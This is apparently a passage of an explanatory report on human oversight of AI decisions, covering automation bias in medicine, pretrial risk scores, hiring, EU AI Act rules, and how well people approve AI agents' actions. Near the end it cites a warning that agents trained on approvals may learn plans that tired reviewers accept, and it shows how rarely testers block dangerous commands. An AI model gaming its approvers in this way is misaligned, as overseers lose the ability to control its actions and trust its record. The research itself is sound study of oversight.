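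"Own odds" are the odds the radiologist would give without the AI. The strength of the evidence is how many times as likely the AI's prediction is for a patient with the condition as for a patient without it. For a radiologist who combined the two correctly, *b* and *d* would both be 1, and she would count only what the AI added to what she already knew. The estimated *b* was 0.26 and the estimated *d* was 0.88, so the radiologists gave the AI's evidence far too little weight compared with their own. The researchers call this automation neglect.

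Automation neglect alone can't explain why the AI sometimes made radiologists' judgments worse, because someone who gives good evidence too little weight still adjusts their judgment in the right direction, just not far enough. The equation fitted best when the researchers also assumed that radiologists ignored the overlap between the AI's prediction and their own reading. The researchers call this error, described earlier, signal dependence neglect.

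Suppose 10% of patients have a certain condition. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and estimates a 50% chance that a patient has it, then learns that the AI estimates 30%. On its own, the AI's figure looks like evidence for the condition, because it raises the odds nearly fourfold, from 1:9 to 3:7. With a *b* of 0.26, she would raise her estimate from 50% to about 59%. But the AI's 30% already takes the shadow into account. If 40% of patients with this pair of estimates have the condition, she should have lowered her estimate, and the AI has made it less accurate.

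Agarwal and colleagues estimate that ignoring the overlap between a reviewer's information and the model's pointed reviewers in the wrong direction in 22.5% of assessments. This is a serious problem for human review because reviewers nearly always examine some of the same material as the model. Telling them to trust the AI more would correct their tendency to give it too little weight, but could push them further in the wrong direction when they ignore the overlap.

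### Splitting the cases

An organisation can stop asking people to combine the two sources if they do it badly. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best way to use the AI's prediction to decide whether each X-ray should go to the AI alone, a radiologist alone or a radiologist with the AI. They did this for one condition at a time and concentrated on airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung.

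Whether a radiologist should be involved depends on the cost of missing a diagnosis. If a miss costs less than about $100, the AI should decide almost every case alone, because a radiologist's time costs about $10 per patient. If a miss is very expensive, radiologists should take part in 51% of cases, and in most of those they should not see the AI's prediction. This split would minimize costly errors and save $4.90 per patient compared with having an unassisted radiologist read every X-ray. If radiologists correctly combined the AI's prediction with their own information, many more cases should go to a radiologist with the AI.

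These are calculations from the experiment, not results from a hospital that tried the split. A radiologist who knows that she receives only the difficult cases may read them differently. The AI also dates from 2019, and the best split for a newer one could be quite different. The finding about people may hold for longer. But 48% of the radiologists improved with the AI, so a hospital might do better to find out who benefits than to apply one rule to everybody.

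### Who gets the benefit of the doubt

Average accuracy doesn't show whether reviewers treat different groups of people alike. Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, tested this in June 2018 with 554 online workers, who each read profiles of 25 US criminal defendants and estimated the chance that each defendant, if released before trial, would miss court or be arrested again. A control group saw only the profiles, while a treatment group also saw a model's risk scores. The profiles included the defendant's race, which the model did not use.

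The researchers measured the score's influence for each defendant with a figure similar to weight on advice, but they compared the two groups' average estimates instead of one person's estimates before and after advice. When the score was higher than people's own estimates, its influence was 25.9% stronger for black defendants than for white ones. For example, if such a score raised the estimate for a white defendant by 10 points, a score the same distance above people's own estimate would raise it by about 12.6 points for a black defendant. Participants were also 36.4% more likely to estimate a risk higher than the score when the defendant was black.

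Race therefore influenced the final predictions even though the model left it out. Participants who saw the score were also less accurate than the score, and more confident participants tended to do worse. They were laypeople, though, and judges may behave differently. Green and Chen cite a study of Kentucky, which in 2011 made risk scores compulsory in decisions about release before trial. The tool recommended immediate release without bail money for 90% of defendants, but the actual rate rose only slightly, to 35%, before falling back towards its old level. The scores had no effect on racial disparities.

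A judge also has to weigh a defendant's liberty against the risk. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2020) point out that better predictions don't necessarily lead to better decisions, because a score may make people focus more on risk and less on other values.

Professionals don't reliably correct an unfair algorithm either. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) tested 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. In summer 2023, each chose 12 times between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums and played a game that measured how much borrowed money they would return. The professionals earned more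 if they chose applicants who had done well.

Some professionals decided alone. Others saw grades from a "fair" AI, which ignored gender and nationality, or from a "generic" one, which favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told the professionals who saw grades which kind of AI they had and showed them what it favoured.

| Help from AI | Gender | Nationality |
|---|---|---|
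| None | Favoured women | Favoured Germans |
| Fair AI | No clear preference | Bias not reduced |
| Generic AI | Favoured men | Favoured Germans |

The professionals followed the discriminatory AI as readily as the fair one, although they knew the difference. But even when an AI gave one applicant a clearly better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. When they overrode the AI, they partly followed their own preferences for one gender or nationality, and these preferences influenced their choices as much with an AI as without one.

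The payments gave people a reason to follow both AIs, since most would have earned more by accepting every recommendation. That may have discouraged them from correcting the discriminatory one, but many real recruiters have similar incentives. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, people put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and they asked for better guidance on when to override the AI.

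A reviewer can increase or reduce unfairness, depending on how her error rates differ between groups. Suppose a classifier is right about 80% of posts in each of two dialects. A moderator overrides 40% of its wrong outputs in both dialects, but she also overrides 10% of its right outputs in her own dialect and 25% in the other. The formula for accuracy after review gives 80% for her own dialect and 68% for the other, so her review creates a 12-point gap where there was none.

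A reviewer who treats both groups alike can also narrow an accuracy gap that the model created. Suppose the classifier is right 90% of the time about one dialect and 60% about the other. If a moderator corrects 40% of its wrong decisions and overturns 10% of its right ones, accuracy becomes 85% for the first dialect and 70% for the second. The gap shrinks from 30 points to 15, but a third of that reduction comes from less accurate decisions about the first dialect.

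### Good months and bad months

Like most experiments of this kind, those by Agarwal and colleagues and by Green and Chen used models that worked about as well as they had in testing, so their results apply to periods when the model is working normally. A malfunction could make the model less accurate than the person, and the 2024 analysis found that combinations of person and model did well in that situation. Review might therefore reduce accuracy slightly most of the time but make up for that loss when the model fails.

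The accuracy formula can test that idea. With a model of accuracy *a*, a reviewer who has detection rate *h* and false rejection rate *f* changes accuracy by (1 − *a*)*h* − *af*. If the model malfunctions in a share *m* of cases, her average effect is:

(1 − *m*) × effect in normal periods + *m* × effect during malfunctions

Suppose the moderator with an *h* of 0.4 and an *f* of 0.1 uses a classifier that is usually 90% accurate but only 30% accurate for 5% of the year, or about 18 days.

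| | Normal period | Malfunction | Whole year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 90% | 30% | 87.0% |
| Moderator keeps the same rates | 85% | 55% | 83.5% |
| Moderator accepts everything until the malfunction, then decides for herself | 90% | 70% | 89.0% |

With the same rates all year, the reviewer gains 25 points during the malfunction but loses 5 in every normal week. The classifier would have to fail for a sixth of the year, or two months, for her to break even. A rare failure therefore isn't enough to justify this kind of review if all errors are equally bad. If the malfunction lasted 5% of the year, errors during it would have to do 3.8 times as much damage as ordinary ones for her to break even. That's plausible if, say, the fault removes every post from people asking for help in an emergency.

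The last row assumes that she is right 70% of the time on her own. In that case, review improves the year's decisions only because she doesn't override the classifier when it works and notices immediately when it fails. In the heart-sound experiment, most participants didn't report that the AI was failing. They were about 8.5 points less accurate than the AI when it was right 90% of the time, and 58 points more accurate when it was always wrong. With those differences, review would improve overall accuracy only if the AI failed completely in more than about one case in eight.

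A reviewer can also help by getting a fault repaired sooner, which no experiment with a fixed set of cases can measure. Suppose the classifier's fault would last for 10% of the year if nobody reviewed its outputs. Accuracy over the year would be 84%. If the moderator reviews everything at her usual rates and the fault lasts just as long, accuracy is 82%. But if her complaints lead to a repair after 1% of the year, accuracy is 84.7%, even though she is no better at judging individual posts. Something like this happened at the University of Michigan, which paused its sepsis alerts after nurses complained that there were too many.

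This possibility complicates the case for splitting X-rays between radiologists and AI. The split saves money by letting the AI decide the cases where it is confident. After a shift like the one in the forum example, the new errors could all be among those cases, and no radiologist would see them. Having radiologists check a random sample of the confident cases would keep most of the savings, and the AI's answers couldn't mislead them if they didn't see those answers.

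## What should rules that require human review demand?

An organisation might not pay for random checks of high-confidence outputs unless the law requires it to. The EU's AI Act classifies many AI systems used by banks, employers and hospitals as high-risk. It lists what the people overseeing these systems must be able to do, but sets no standard for how well they must do it.

### The AI Act

Article 14 mainly concerns providers, the companies that develop AI systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, a provider must supply a high-risk system in a way that enables the people overseeing it to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

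1. Understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions.
2. Remain aware of automation bias.
3. Interpret the system's output correctly.
4. Decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output.
5. Interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

Awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard, since telling people to stay sceptical made hardly any difference in Peters and Scharlau's experiment. The article also has no matching requirement about underreliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it is still hard to define when oversight is "effective" or when an overseer understands a system well enough.

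The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely, for example by matching faces on camera. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Suppose each rejects 40% of false matches and 10% of true ones. If their mistakes are unrelated, at least one will reject 1 − 0.6² = 64% of false matches and 1 − 0.9² = 19% of true ones. The second person adds much less if the same resemblance fools them both. EU or national law can waive this check for police, border, migration and asylum authorities, whose mistakes can be especially harmful.

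Article 26 covers deployers, the organisations that use the systems. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, they must choose overseers with the necessary "competence, training and authority", and support them. They must also:

- make sure the input data they control are relevant and representative
- monitor the system, and suspend it and alert the provider and the authorities if they have reason to think it presents a risk
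- keep its automatic logs for at least six months
- tell people when a high-risk system makes or assists decisions about them, for example on credit or jobs.

Enough time for each case might count as support, but the article doesn't mention workload. Deployers that break such rules risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026) in *The EU AI Act*. They also cite a survey in which only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready for their new obligations.

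These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late, according to the recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education and essential services, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, which probably includes most AI for reading medical scans. The law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* give both dates.

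### When a human decision is only nominal

An older law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), already restricts decisions made by software alone. With some exceptions, its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to such decisions if they have legal or similarly significant effects. A bank might try to avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever its software recommends, but European data protection authorities have said that human involvement must be more than "a token gesture", as Ben Green (2022) reports in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*.

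The EU Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German agency that sells credit scores to banks. The Court ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it, rejecting SCHUFA's argument that the banks made the decisions. So if a low score almost always leads to a refusal, Article 22 still applies even when a bank employee signs the refusal.

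It is harder to show that an employee really made the decision. According to Green, some official guidance warns that decisions may count as solely automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. That could encourage organisations to demand overrides for their own sake. Suppose a bank's model is right about 980 of 1,000 applications, and the bank tells its staff to override at least 100 to prove they are deciding for themselves. Even if they catch all 20 errors, they must also reverse 80 correct decisions, which lowers accuracy from 98% to 92%.

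### Ben Green's objection

Green surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on human oversight of government algorithms. His argument against them goes like this:

1. Governments treat human oversight as a safeguard that makes it acceptable to use algorithms in high-stakes decisions.
2. People can't reliably provide the oversight that these policies expect.
3. The policies therefore make faulty algorithms look safe, and agencies adopt them.
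4. When an algorithm does harm, the blame falls on its reviewer instead of the people who chose it.

Twenty of the surveyed policies restricted "solely" automated decisions, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven asked for "meaningful" human involvement. None of those seven defined "meaningful" precisely, but they suggested that reviewers should understand the algorithm, avoid depending on it and have the authority to disagree with it.

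To show that people can't do this, Green cites experiments like those in earlier sections and evidence from police and courts. Police in London judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Judges in several parts of the United States often overrode recommendations to release defendants, and some were harsher towards black defendants than towards white defendants with the same score. This evidence shows that oversight often fails, but it doesn't show that failure is inevitable. In the pooled experiments described earlier, people and AI together did better than either alone when the people were better at the task than the AI.

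Green's best example of false reassurance is *State v. Loomis* (2016). The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS risk scores in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion, and required a list of concerns about the tool to accompany each score. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score is useless if it never changes a sentence, and if it does change sentences, it has the influence that worried the court. The case shows how discretion reassured one court, but not how many agencies would have rejected an algorithm if they couldn't have promised human review.

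Green's example of misplaced blame comes from Detroit, where police wrongly arrested a black man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigators, and the department disciplined two officers. Yet by Green's account, the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. An investigator who rejected every match would have been right far more often than one who accepted every match. The chief and the suppliers had much more control than the investigators over whether the police used the system.

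### Approval before adoption

Green proposes what he calls institutional oversight, in which an agency must justify using an algorithm before adopting it. He would ban some uses outright, such as police facial recognition. For the rest, the algorithm's role would depend on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is, judged by its test results, its transparency and what is at stake.

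| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs a lot of discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | People decide, using the algorithm only if research shows that it helps | People decide alone |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | The algorithm decides most or all cases | People decide, using the algorithm only if research shows that it helps |

If people will work with the algorithm, the agency has to show by experiment that they can oversee it and that it improves their decisions. Green would test laypeople first, because such experiments are quick and cheap, and then the professionals who would use it. The agency would also need a plan to monitor the reviewers afterwards, for example by checking their overrides for racial disparities.

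The public or an elected body would then have to approve the agency's report. Green models this on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology. They must publish a report on the technology's uses and effects, and the council discusses it at a public meeting.

This proposal's main advantage is that it moves the burden of proof from critics to agencies, which would have to show that review works. But Green has no evidence that councils would make better choices than agencies, and a private bank has no council to approve its plans. Results from before adoption can also stop being valid after a dataset shift, so the monitoring matters as much as the approval.

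The article in The Parliament Magazine made a narrower proposal, that the draft AI Act require randomised trials of human oversight as part of the checks a high-risk system must pass before use. It argued that nobody should deploy a system in its tested form if reviewers couldn't prevent its biases. Article 14, as adopted, requires no such trial.

### Three replies

Some reviewers do correct errors, as the child-welfare workers in Pennsylvania did when risk scores were too low, and this is one objection to Green. He cites the study of those workers but weighs it against evidence that wrong outputs made experts' judgements worse. A few examples can't justify a general assumption that review works, but they do suggest that a regulator should ask what information a reviewer has that the algorithm lacks.

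Another argument for human review is that people need a way to contest decisions, however well reviewers perform on average. Someone refused a loan, for example, can explain that the bank's records confuse him with somebody else. Green objects that many people lack the knowledge or means to appeal, that appeals are slow, and that reviewers are poor at judging algorithms.

His last point is weaker for appeals than for routine review, because people with a good case may be more likely to appeal. Suppose a bank rejects 1,000 applicants, 50 of them wrongly. Forty of those 50 appeal, and so do 100 of the 950 who were correctly rejected. A loan officer overturns 40% of wrong rejections and 10% of correct ones.

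| | Wrong refusals overturned | Right refusals overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Officer reviews all 1,000 refusals | 20 | 95 |
| Officer reviews only the 140 appeals | 16 | 10 |

The same officer does more harm than good when she reviews everything, but slightly more good than harm when she hears appeals, even if the applicants tell her nothing new. She should do better if they bring evidence. Appeals can't replace checks on the model, though, because ten people whom the bank wrongly refused never appeal. People also can't appeal a decision they don't know about, so Article 26's duty to inform them is important.

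The third reply is that organisations could design review better. Green accepts that measures such as cognitive forcing would probably bring some improvement, but doubts that they would solve the problem. Agencies usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to check its predictions. And even perfect reviewers couldn't make it acceptable to use an algorithm for an unjust purpose, such as surveillance that violates people's rights.

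Gaube and colleagues are more hopeful than Green, partly because they define oversight more broadly. Green uses the term for a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm produces an output. Gaube and colleagues call this the real-time layer and add two others: a systemic layer, in which developers watch for problems across many cases and retrain or redesign the system, and a compliance layer, in which officials enforce the rules. Green also wants agencies to monitor algorithms after adoption, so the two sides disagree more about how much to expect from the person reviewing the output than about what organisations should do.

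### What a rule could require

The most direct way to find out whether reviewers catch errors is to test them with known errors. Before adopting a system, an organisation can do this using old cases with known outcomes. Afterwards, it can plant wrong outputs among the real ones and remove them before they take effect. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend such planted errors, which they call canaries. If a reviewer misses the planted errors, her employer could give her a break, a different task or more training.

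Measuring one reviewer's detection rate takes many planted errors. If she catches 8 of 20, her true rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 64% (95% confidence interval). If she catches 40 of 100, the range narrows to about 30% to 50%. Her employer also has to count how many correct outputs she rejects, or she could pass the test by rejecting everything. Planting errors can change her behaviour too. If one output in 1,000 is wrong and her employer plants ten more errors per 1,000, she has good reason to become more suspicious than the real outputs warrant. Planted errors can't test whether she would catch kinds of error that nobody has thought of.

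Recording a reviewer's decision before and after she sees the output shows whether the output improved her decision or made it worse. It also gives the organisation an up-to-date measure of how well reviewers decide without the output. The heart-sound experiment suggests that it doesn't reliably improve her decisions. A bank could save time by recording first decisions for only a random sample of cases.

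| Requirement | Failure it addresses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Test reviewers with known errors | Nobody knows how many errors they catch | Works as a measurement in many experiments, but its effect on reviewers' later performance is less clear |
| Log first and final decisions | Accuracy figures hide the effect of the output on the reviewer | Works as a measurement, while deciding first has had mixed effects |
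| Make deployers and developers monitor drift | One reviewer sees too few cases | Researchers have tested detection software on past data, but not this division of duties |
| Limit workload | Tired or hurried reviewers stop checking | Detection falls during long sessions, but this doesn't show which limits would help |
| Give reviewers real authority and the right incentives | Reviewers approve errors to avoid trouble or meet targets | Accountability for accuracy reduced errors in a 2000 laboratory experiment, but authority itself remains largely untested |

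Drift monitoring needs both the provider and the hospital. The provider can compare data from many hospitals, while each hospital knows more about its own patients and what later happened to them. If a radiologist's overrides are recorded only in the hospital's logs, the provider may never learn about a fault that affects all its customers.

A reviewer needs more than an override button to have authority. Mitchell and colleagues want organisations to separate the reviewer's job from the jobs of people who benefit when an output goes through, and to drop targets that reward speed. If a loan officer has to explain to her manager every time she overrides the system, but never when she accepts its output, she has a good reason to accept it.

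A regulator could combine these ideas by asking for three figures from the same set of cases: how often the algorithm alone is right, how often people alone are right, and how often reviewed decisions are right under a normal workload. The organisation would measure them before adopting the algorithm and again after major updates. The regulator could then tell whether review improves decisions, which it cannot learn from a training certificate or an override rate. Where some mistakes do much more harm than others, the organisation would need to count serious errors separately.

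### Approving an agent's actions

All these proposals are harder to apply to AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps using tools such as a web browser or a command line. The user who sets the task often has to approve the steps too. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the user then has to follow the agent's plan, judge each action and foresee its consequences, while the agent produces information faster than the user can read it.

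Each step can also look harmless by itself. An agent might ask to copy a customer list into a folder, then ask ten minutes later to make the folder public. A reviewer who has forgotten what is in the folder may approve both. Article 14's power to reverse an output is little help once strangers have downloaded the list.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports how often people approve such actions. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, can ask permission before it runs a command, and users approved 97% of these requests. That figure is weak evidence of carelessness, since most commands are safe and a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them. Users rejected 39% of the whole plans the agent proposed, but they may have had reasons other than safety.

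In a more informative experiment from the same article, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use the agent and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked only 143 of these commands (13.6%), and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Only six of the commands that testers blocked got past the automatic check, so using both would have stopped 943.

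Anthropic published these results to promote the automatic check, which it was making the default for many customers. The testers also worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. The article doesn't report how often the testers or the check blocked harmless commands, or whether the dangerous request came at a random moment, so the people who had already faced 50 requests may simply have been those who click faster. Still, a detection rate of 13.6% for clearly dangerous commands is very low.

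Small risks add up over a long task. If each of *n* steps has a chance *e* of being dangerous, and the reviewer catches a share *h* of dangerous steps, the chance that at least one gets through is:

1 − [1 − *e*(1 − *h*)]ⁿ

If the steps are independent and each has a 1% risk of error, the chance of at least one uncaught error in 50 steps is about 40% without review, 35% with a reviewer who catches 13.6% of errors, and 5% with a check that catches 89%.

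People also find ways to avoid approval requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. By June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. A law that required approval for every action might therefore make people click more often without reviewing the actions more carefully.

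*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people can't approve every action in a long chain. It recommends human decisions at set points, depending on how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is. For example, a developer might let an agent edit a draft freely but require approval before it deletes a database. The paper also recommends AI-assisted oversight and reviewing actions in batches. Batch review makes it easier to see how actions fit together, but it is suitable only for actions that someone can still undo.

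Mitchell and colleagues go further and argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", because extended use of AI wears down the attention and skill that reviewing requires. They recommend breaks, rotation between tasks and regular practice without AI. Their article is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from people using AI for tasks other than oversight, such as writing essays. The fall from 17% to 5% is consistent with fatigue, but it doesn't show a lasting loss of skill.

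They also consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that she has to authorise as it works. Practice may help her learn which actions are risky, but it also exposes her to more requests that turn out to be harmless.

Approvals can mislead developers as well. Mitchell and colleagues warn that agents trained on approvals may learn to produce plans that tired people accept. The same problem affects the Singapore proposal to relax approval requirements for agents that have proved reliable. Suppose an agent attempts 20 dangerous actions in 1,000, and its reviewers catch 13.6% of them. The log will show about three blocked actions, and the agent will look almost seven times as safe as it is. Its developer would need independent tests, or a careful audit of a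 random sample of approved actions, to know whether the agent was reliable enough for approval requirements to be relaxed.
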